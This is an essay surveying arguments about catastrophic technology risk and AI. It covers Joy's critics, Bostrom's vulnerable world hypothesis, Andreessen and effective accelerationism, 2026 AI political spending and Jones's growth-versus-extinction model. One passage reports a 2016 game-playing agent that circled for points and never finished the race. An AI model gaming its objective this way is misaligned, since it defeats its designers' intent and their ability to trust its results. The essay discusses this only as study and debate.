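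The philosopher Max More, whose Extropy Institute promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, objected to relinquishment on practical and moral grounds in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought it obvious that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical and military benefits, when they had not even managed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. If only the responsible countries complied, he argued, they would disarm themselves and leave the power to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to move faster and put more effort into defences.

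In his moral argument, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else. The wager works only if the precaution is effective and requires little sacrifice, and More thought relinquishment met neither condition. People die of disease and ageing every day, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity", and delaying new technology would mean that many died who could have been saved. He added that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge above mere survival. Few of the other critics would agree with him on this. If humanity died out, the search for knowledge would end too, so anyone who values it has a strong reason to care about survival.

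John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, questioned Joy's claim that society had "no brakes". *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) accuses forecasters of tunnel vision because they extend a technical trend and ignore the courts, customers, regulators and protesters who will redirect it. Nuclear power, for example, fell far short of forecasts. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would power homes and that cars would run on reactors the size of a typewriter. In 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

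Their main recent example is genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought its spread was inevitable. Within a few years European regulators had obstructed it, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and American grain buyers were rejecting shipments. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when it turned up in other crops.

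That is good evidence against Joy's premise about commerce, since a company stops making products that nobody will buy. It is less relevant to his lone biologist, who has no customers or shareholders.

Brown and Duguid also deny that self-replication is unstoppable. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can change that environment, as the use of sewers and quarantine showed. They cite Thomas Malthus as a warning. In the 1790s he argued that population could double every 25 years, which would have multiplied it 256 times by 2000. It grew about sixfold, doubling roughly every 77 years. His mistake helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor, and Brown and Duguid feared that exaggerating the dangers of technology would lead to a loss of civil liberties.

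They still wanted Joy to speak out, because warnings can lead to the institutions that prevent a disaster. They hoped he would be proved wrong partly because people had listened to him. That makes his forecast hard to judge, since a century without disaster would be consistent with either a false alarm or a warning that worked.

### The biological-weapons precedent

Joy based his hopes for relinquishment on the precedent of biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without asking anything in return. In Joy's account, officials realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, and a similar treaty on chemical weapons in 1993.

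The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then expanded its own programme, employing tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

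Joy wanted "a verification regime similar to that for biological weapons", on a much larger scale. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors when he wrote, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, is a better model. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although inspectors cannot be sure of finding what a government conceals.

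The Soviet case also bears on the arguments of Joy's critics. As Kurzweil warned, work continued in secret and beyond the reach of outside regulators, but a superpower ran it and terrorists gained no monopoly. The United States had disarmed unilaterally, which More considered reckless. Yet it kept its nuclear deterrent and its defensive research, and no enemy attacked it with the weapons it had given up. The renunciation probably reduced the number of countries with biological arsenals. That would be a success for an ordinary arms treaty, but Joy feared technologies that could cause a catastrophe if even one programme continued.

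Biological weapons were also comparatively easy to give up. They act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the army that uses them, which limited their military value. Joy recognised that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to give up, because the same laboratories would make both profitable products and weapons. He expected companies protecting trade secrets and citizens protecting their privacy to strongly resist inspections.

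### How Joy's dates have fared

Joy attached rough dates to nanotechnology and robots, but not to an engineered plague.

| Joy's forecast in 2000 | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | 2010 | Wrong; the industry stayed with silicon |
| Breakthrough that makes molecular assemblers possible | about 2020 | Nobody has publicly shown one |
| Computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 | 2030 | Roughly on course |
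| An intelligent robot becomes possible | 2030 | Software far advanced; robot bodies well behind |

An assembler is a machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, molecule by molecule. In his exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s. That forecast has a few years left, but little now suggests that it will come true.

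Joy's forecast for computers has held up even though his reason for it failed. The Nvidia figures Kurzweil gave in 2025 imply about 200,000 times as much computing per dollar as in 2000. At the average pace since 2000, the factor would pass a million around 2030. The comparison somewhat favours Joy's forecast because it measures specialised chips against ordinary personal computers.

Brown and Duguid have a mixed record by the same test. They were right that nobody had a practical route from computer simulations of nanomachines to working ones. But they wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and language models have since passed that level. They also cite experts at a robotics conference in 2000 who rated the possibility that robots would displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

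Joy thought it was only "a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species. The step looks large for physical robots, because a machine that copied itself would need mines, chip factories and power stations, or human suppliers. It is smaller for software, because anyone with an AI system's files and enough computers can run another copy.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Joy's case depends on three particular technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

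The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
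- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. Such an event would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. Bostrom claims that nobody could reasonably be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He gives no date or probability, so unlike Joy he is not making a forecast.

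Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb that uses it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

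Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. A government might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would guess the reason and some would talk. Scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. After the first cities had burned, governments would try to confiscate glass and batteries, using police raids and summary executions. In Bostrom's optimistic version people abandon their cities and live without electricity, while in the pessimistic one factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

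The story illustrates how much depended on a physical fact that no policymaker chose, but it is not evidence that any such easy method exists. Releasing a lot of energy usually takes a lot of concentrated material, which protects the world from many imaginable black balls. Self-replication is the obvious way around that limit, because an organism gathers its own material as it spreads. Joy's old premise therefore makes biology the most worrying field.

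"Easy nukes" is one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, which differ in who does the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction and now have the means |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states that gain by attacking before a rival does |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Vast numbers of people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons |
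| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Nobody on purpose; a technology carries a hidden risk |

Type 1 depends on how many people have the means. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If 100,000 people had the skill to make a devastating weapon, and a rate of one in a million applied to them as to everyone else, the chance that at least one of them wanted to use it would be about 10%. If ten million people had the skill, it would be a near certainty. The proportion of dangerous people is the same in both cases, so Dertouzos's constant ratio is little reassurance.

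A "safe first strike" would have been possible in the Cold War if submarines had been easy to track and missiles easy to destroy on the ground. Each side would then have had to fear that the other would attack first. In Bostrom's climate example, the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or farmer could cause that much warming, and each would have little reason to stop emitting greenhouse gases.

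The strangelets in Type 0 are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into a different form and destroy the Earth. Physicists consider the risk from their experiments negligible, but experts make mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo hydrogen-bomb test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Some years earlier, scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

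### The number of draws

The urn also gives a simple way to see how acceleration affects risk. Let $q$ be the chance that any one invention ruins civilisation, and $N$ the number of inventions. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one ruinous invention is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

In a hypothetical case, $q$ is 1 in 10,000. If people make 100 important inventions per decade for five decades, $N$ is 500 and the risk is about 5%. If the number instead starts at 100 and doubles each decade, to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, the total is 3,100 and the risk over the same fifty years is about 27%. More than half of the inventions, and a similar share of the danger, fall in the last decade.

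The risk is higher only because there are more draws, not because any single invention has become more dangerous. At the steady rate, it would take 310 years to make 3,100 inventions and reach the same 27% risk. Acceleration makes the danger arrive sooner, but whether it also changes the total risk over all future time depends on further assumptions. The benefits come from the same draws, so in this model a forecaster who promises the cures and wealth of 3,100 inventions instead of 500 is also predicting a higher risk of ruin.

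The answer is just as sensitive to $q$, which nobody knows.

| Chance of ruin per invention | 500 inventions | 3,100 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 3% |

The survival of humanity through thousands of inventions, which an optimist might cite, counts against the top row but cannot exclude the middle one. If $q$ were 1 in 10,000, a civilisation would still have a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 inventions unharmed. The historical record may also mislead, because only survivors can consult it and because inventions as different as a stone axe and a synthetic virus shouldn't be assigned the same $q$.

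The model leaves out defensive inventions such as vaccines and detectors, some of which would lower the risk of later draws. Bostrom allows for this when he says that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. If protective inventions arrived early enough, $q$ would fall as $N$ rose, and the 27% figure would be too high.

### The remedies and their price

Bostrom considers four general remedies. Like Joy's critics, he dismisses complete relinquishment, arguing that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks selective restraint makes sense for technologies such as a method of enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not compensate for making bombs easier to build. He also recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The order matters even if every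 possible technology will exist one day, because a vaccine is worth much more if it arrives before the pathogen.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual (the people who want mass destruction) would cut the risk of a Type 1 disaster by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a disaster would require. The number might be one, if each could kill everyone, or thousands, if each could destroy only a town. If this uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the residual lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of the smaller range and 5% of the larger.

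His other two remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the first with an extreme example, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

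Police cannot restrain their own government from a first strike, so Bostrom's answer to Type 2a is a global authority able to stop states from using a destructive technology. That authority would also have to deal with countries that refused to monitor their citizens. In a world where one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, a country that put privacy first would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

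Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that people who knew everything they said was on record might become cautious and conventional. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never permit an alternative. He does not say whether the protection would justify these risks, only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason for such measures. He suggests starting with narrower ones, such as background checks for workers in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA so that laboratories need not own the machines.

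### Objections to Bostrom

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a system after a particular black ball came into view. A laboratory might publish a result that looks harmless, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. He also points out that both superpowers regarded nuclear weapons as a mortal threat for decades without getting rid of them. He grants that a greater danger might have produced greater efforts, but calls this shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation.

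In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. He argues that invention is not a random draw, because each technology grows out of others. Researchers could therefore map the possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares a sceptic of such mapping to a driver whose car has broken down. The driver sees thousands of bewildering parts, but a mechanic with a good mental map soon finds the fault.

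Bostrom had already qualified the metaphor by suggesting that some balls have a telltale texture and that elastic bands connect others. Differential technological development makes no sense without such clues. The comparison with a mechanic also has a weakness, since mechanics learned their trade on cars that had already broken down. A good map would itself be dangerous, because marking the black balls to warn people away would also show them where to look, which is Szilard's dilemma. Ćirković's proposal seems most useful for broad fields, where a map can guide funding without explaining how to make anything dangerous.

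Ćirković also criticises Bostrom for saying little about who makes up the apocalyptic residual. He argues that totalitarian rule makes this group larger. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance state could create some of the people it was built to catch. He therefore wants governments to resist totalitarianism and help people leave extremist movements. He offers both of his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework.

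By Bostrom's arithmetic, though, the size of the residual matters little. If halving it lowers the risk by 5% or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similar amount, and policing that stopped most attacks would easily offset that increase.

The danger of permanent tyranny is harder to offset. Surveillance and global governance might reduce catastrophic risk but increase existential risk. Bostrom replies that a system designed carefully in calm times, with several independent bodies sharing control, could be safer than one that frightened governments rushed to build after an attack. But the safeguards would have to last as long as the danger did. A world government with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling to a tyrant would have about a 10% chance of doing so within a century.

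## Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen finds worldwide surveillance more frightening than the dangers Bostrom wants it to prevent. Andreessen helped write the first popular graphical web browser and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) describes AI as mathematics and code that anyone can learn to build. In the full text on a16z's website, he adds that stopping its spread might take a world government that controlled every computer, in which case "we would not have a society left to protect".

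That essay came out in June 2023. In October, Andreessen published a broader manifesto that borrows from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible.

### Andreessen's answers to six dangers

Andreessen argues that AI would bring large benefits by adding to human intelligence, which people used to create science, medicine and law. He claims that this intelligence raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Estimates of average income suggest a factor in the tens, though they capture inventions such as antibiotics poorly. He expects that every child would have an AI tutor and every scientist an AI assistant, and that people could attempt to cure all diseases.

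He then considers five common fears, rejects four of them and adds a sixth danger of his own.

| Danger | Andreessen's answer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | A machine has no motives | Denial |
| Harmful output ruins society | Censorship is the greater threat | Denial |
| Mass unemployment | Higher productivity creates new demand and new jobs | Denial |
| Extreme inequality | Sellers earn most by reaching everyone | Denial |
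| Criminals, terrorists and hostile states misuse AI | Enforce existing laws and use AI for defence | Offset claim |
| China dominates AI | The West should develop and adopt AI faster | Offset claim |

On misuse, he points out that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that defenders can use the same AI as attackers. He sees "no question" that the world would become much safer if the people who want to restrict AI worked on defence instead.

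Criminal law deters through fear of prison, so it does not deter attackers who are willing to die. Equal access to AI also does not settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which is why the programmer Vitalik Buterin later proposed speeding up defensive technologies first.

Andreessen's fear of China is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI will spread "like air", because the West cannot keep a lead for long in a technology that anyone can build. A lasting lead would be possible only because the best systems need scarce chips and large data centres, which governments can regulate without seizing everyone's computer.

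He also questions his opponents' motives, using economists' account of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, while bootleggers made money from the ban. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups. This is a reasonable concern, since large companies can afford more lawyers. But a16z makes money when governments leave its start-ups alone, so the same suspicion applies to Andreessen, and neither side's financial interest shows whether AI is dangerous.

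### Growth and the list of enemies

Andreessen (2023) bases his argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on economic growth. He believes that everything good follows from growth and that stagnation leads to infighting, collapse and death. He says growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it for ever, because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He uses the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, in which inventions lower prices, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand pays for more inventions.

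Kurzweil thought the acceleration described by his law of accelerating returns would continue even through world wars. Andreessen cites the law but wants people to propel technology deliberately "to ensure the fulfillment" of it, which implies that they could also prevent it. In effect, he agrees with Brown and Duguid that society can slow technology down, but he wants it to stop doing so.

Andreessen gives numbers for some benefits but no dates. He thinks the Earth could support 50 billion people. He also wants everyone to have the energy that people in rich countries use now, and then 1,000 times as much. Americans use an average of about 10 kilowatts each. A thousand times that, for today's eight billion people, would equal about two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, even if it came from clean fusion, and it would warm the planet by tens of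 degrees. He hopes that people will settle other planets, so they might use much of the energy elsewhere, and he may have meant the number only rhetorically. But he doesn't consider the other effects of such growth.

The phrase "existential risk" appears once in the manifesto, first in a list of names for what Andreessen calls a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He treats existential risk as a bad idea to defeat and does not estimate its probability. Outside the list he uses the word "risk" once, to say that he believes in it, along with "leaps into the unknown". In June he had at least argued that AI would not kill everyone, but in October he attributed such fears to resentment.

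### Effective accelerationism and its physics

The e/acc movement grew out of conversations on Twitter in 2022. One of its founders used the name Beff Jezos, and Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He now runs Extropic, which unveiled prototype hardware for energy-saving AI chips in October 2025. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to derive the movement's aims from thermodynamics.

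Jezos and bayeslord start from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source can rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more energy. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and companies and states do the same on a larger scale. Jezos and bayeslord regard capitalism as a form of intelligence because it directs resources to where they are useful. They conclude that people should accelerate this process and follow the "will of the universe". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies the supposed natural tendency towards more complex and intelligent life as the core of e/acc.

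The theorem behind the argument is about whether a process can run backwards. In simplified form,

$$\frac{P(\text{process})}{P(\text{reverse process})} = e^{\Delta S/k}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the total entropy the process produces and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. If a process produces a lot of entropy, its reverse is extremely unlikely. That helps to explain why a bacterium that has divided doesn't merge again and turn back into sugar. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse. It doesn't rank one future above another, and it doesn't favour intelligence. A forest fire dissipates in hours the energy that trees took decades to store.

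Even if the universe does tend in some direction, it does not follow that people should want to go that way. A commenter on the post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her body to feed the soil. Anyone who rejects the doctor's reasoning needs some other reason to accept the founders' conclusion.

Effective accelerationists have a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They say regulators rely on crude models of a complicated economy, so a market in which many people try different things will find better uses for a new technology. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. Andreessen makes a similar argument, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner has the knowledge scattered among buyers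 and sellers.

This argument is strong for ordinary products, because a failed experiment costs its investors some money and others learn from it. But greater variety also makes extreme failures more likely, and selection works only if something survives. In Bostrom's urn analogy, freer experimentation means drawing more balls, which raises the chance of drawing a catastrophic one.

The founders differ most from Andreessen over the future of human beings. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to spread through space. They compare fear of such successors to an earlier species' fear of evolving into something else. Andreessen names both founders among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but he calls the techno-capital machine pro-human and wants a much larger human population.

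Andreessen doesn't expect machines to replace humanity and would consider it a disaster, while the founders of effective accelerationism might consider it progress. Their view depends largely on whether the machines would be conscious. They argue that evolution would weed out unconscious "zombie" intelligences, which would compete less well. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a comment that identifies this claim as a crux and rejects the accusation that Jezos doesn't care about consciousness. The founders offer no evidence for this claim about evolution, and nobody knows whether consciousness gives an intelligent system any advantage.

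### Whether a tool needs goals to be dangerous

Andreessen calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that evolution shaped animals to compete for survival, but AI is code that people own and control. He says it "doesn't have goals" and won't come alive any more than a toaster will.

Accidents and misuse can be catastrophic even if the machine has no motive, just as a virus can do harm without having goals. A loss of control does require a system to act as if it had a goal, but the system doesn't need to be alive to do that. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire. It didn't want anything in the way an animal does, but it pursued points in a way its designers had not intended.

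The example of the boat in a video game does not show that a machine would kill everyone. Andreessen is right that software has no inherited drive to survive, and people who fear AI need to explain why training would produce something similar. He also reasonably asks them what observation would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Developers have since begun to publish tests of dangerous capabilities, which partly answer the second question. His own prediction of a much safer world has no date or measure, so it fails his requirement that a claim be testable.

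Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen as saying that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but is still only a "technical development" that responds to prompts. These claims are compatible, since a hydrogen bomb is powerful and has no goals. He also accepts that AI can do harm when terrorists or the Chinese government use it, but he denies that it could do harm against its owners' wishes.

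That denial is hard to reconcile with some of Andreessen's other descriptions of AI. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, objects that Andreessen calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" when he promises benefits but describes AI as just code when he dismisses dangers. Jacobs calls this a bait and switch. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves and not what it feels, but "hostile" could describe behaviour in the same way, so an AI could be hostile without feeling anything. Andreessen also predicts that AI will become the "control layer for everything in the world", and software with that role could cause a disaster through an ordinary fault.

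### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen argues in the manifesto that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, from causes such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Max More had made a similar argument against Joy, but Andreessen goes further by calling such deaths "a form of murder".

If failing to save someone is murder, so are many other choices, such as funding a cryptocurrency instead of a vaccine. People who speed up AI would also be responsible for anyone their systems killed. The argument is more convincing as a reminder that people also die because of caution. Those deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which patients a delayed drug would have saved.

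The number of lives lost by delaying AI depends on how many deaths AI could prevent. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths, and slowing it down postponed this by one year. The delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation also counted people not yet born. Economists have built formal models of this trade-off.

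A small chance of everyone dying can therefore outweigh a very large number of ordinary deaths, but this justifies a delay only if the delay reduces that chance. Andreessen can reply that a pause may achieve nothing if researchers don't use the time to make AI safer, or may increase the danger if less careful developers catch up. The number of deaths a delay would cause is also uncertain, because new technology spreads slowly and delaying AI by a year may not delay cures by a year.

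### Nuclear power and the precautionary principle

Andreessen's main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon proposed building 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, and the country ended up with about a tenth of that. Andreessen says the failure to deploy nuclear power widely was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and he blames it on the precautionary principle.

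The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states a weak form, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger forms, developers must show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. Andreessen's complaint that the principle would have prevented almost all progress since fire applies only to the strong form. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, especially on air pollution, though Andreessen says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power.

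Andreessen is largely right about the harm caused by caution over nuclear power. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and it also warms the climate. Where fear of reactors kept coal plants running, more people died. France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years, which shows that a determined government could have chosen nuclear power instead. But regulation was only part of the reason utilities in the United States cancelled reactor orders. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made construction expensive.

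The nuclear example is a good guide for technologies whose worst accidents are limited. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. That toll is terrible but far short of a civilisational catastrophe, and engineers learned from the accident. Andreessen's lesson applies to AI only if the worst AI accident would also leave people able to learn from it.

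Nuclear fission also produced the bomb, and few people think governments should have controlled plutonium less strictly. Governments could have allowed more reactors while still guarding bomb materials closely. This suggests a similar approach to AI, with light rules for most uses and strict rules for the few capabilities that could cause mass death.

*The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), a policy essay from Andreessen's firm, argued that governments should presume innovation to be legal and require regulators to prove the need for any rule. It also argued that rules should cover the use of AI, not its development. Regulating only use would spare start-ups having to anticipate every misuse of their products. But it would not protect against a system that escapes control during development, and it works poorly once anyone can download a dangerous model. Regulators may also get the proof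 they need only after irreversible harm has occurred.

McCune also cites early American aviation as an industry held back by regulation, though by his own account the problem was a patchwork of inconsistent rules, which Congress replaced in 1938 with a single federal system. He says the delay in coherent oversight slowed both growth and improvements in safety. That is a good argument against fifty different state AI laws, but it also suggests that a national regulator can help an industry.

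### Failed alarms and the risks of stagnation

The optimists argue more convincingly from history than from the nature of AI. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade. Instead, farmers grew far more food with new varieties of wheat and rice, which is why Andreessen lists the Green Revolution among technology's successes. He also recalls warnings in the 2000s and 2010s that outsourcing and automation would destroy jobs, but by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

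Stagnation has dangers of its own, and even Bostrom rejects it as a permanent condition. A poorer world with less technology would be worse at stopping a natural pandemic or limiting climate change. Andreessen adds that if people cannot all get richer, they will fight over what there is.

Andreessen takes many of his failed alarms from the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new technology. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they appear in the archive. Candidates include the public-health scientists who warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people. Companies sold it for decades anyway. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, and governments later phased them out. A fair count would include such warnings, as well as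 those that look mistaken only because people acted on them and prevented the harm.

Some people who share Andreessen's hopes reject his arguments. *Why AI may not save the world* is a reply by a private-equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish" on AI but considers Andreessen's understanding of it "superficial at best".

### Money and politics in 2025 and 2026

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. In August 2025 their firm and other donors launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds that favours light federal regulation of AI. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), the network reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025, and Andreessen and Horowitz had given $12.5 million each. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made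 Big Tech a foil*, put the two men's total contributions for the 2026 midterm elections at $116 million, mainly to Republicans.

The network's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival group that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost his primary in June. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First.

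The comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates had safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI groups' largest general-election bet also failed. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. This is a political problem for Andreessen, although voters can be wrong about a technology, just as investors can.

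Andreessen had meanwhile become more confident about what AI can do. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that developers had already reached artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental work. Hale (2026) reported the remark in June in *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. Andreessen's firm had also re-released its 2023 podcast on the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, and still described fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced in the summary.

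If Andreessen is right about when human-level AI arrived, several months have passed since then without a catastrophe, which is mild evidence in his favour. But most people who fear a loss of control worry about systems well beyond human level, and by his own account those are now closer.

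## Economic models that weigh faster growth against extinction risk

Andreessen says that delaying AI leads to deaths, while people who fear AI say that rushing it could kill everyone. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, built a model in which both can be right. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that a technology speeds up economic growth but has some chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should use it before they stop. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) is the journal version.

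### How long to run a dangerous technology

The model uses these symbols:

- $c$ is yearly consumption per person, which starts at $c_0 = 1$.
- $g$ is the growth rate of consumption while people use the AI. Jones sets it at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years.
- $\delta$ is the hazard rate, the yearly chance that the AI kills everyone. He sets it at 1%.
- $T$ is the number of years for which people use the AI.
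- $u(c)$ is the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption $c$. Being dead has a utility of zero.
- $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Formally, $v(c) = u(c)/(u'(c)\,c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of one more unit of consumption.

After $T$ years, people have a consumption of $c_0e^{gT}$ if they are still alive, which has a probability of $e^{-\delta T}$. One more year of AI adds a fraction $g$ to everyone's consumption, but it also has a probability $\delta$ of ending lives worth $v(c)$ times that consumption. People should therefore continue until

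$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

With Jones's numbers, the right-hand side is 10. For the left-hand side, he notes that a year of American life is typically valued at about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so $v$ is now about 6.

Jones first tries logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Then $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$ and $v(c)$ equals $u(c)$, so people should stop when yearly utility reaches 10. That requires $\ln c = 4$, so consumption must grow 55-fold. At 10% a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%.

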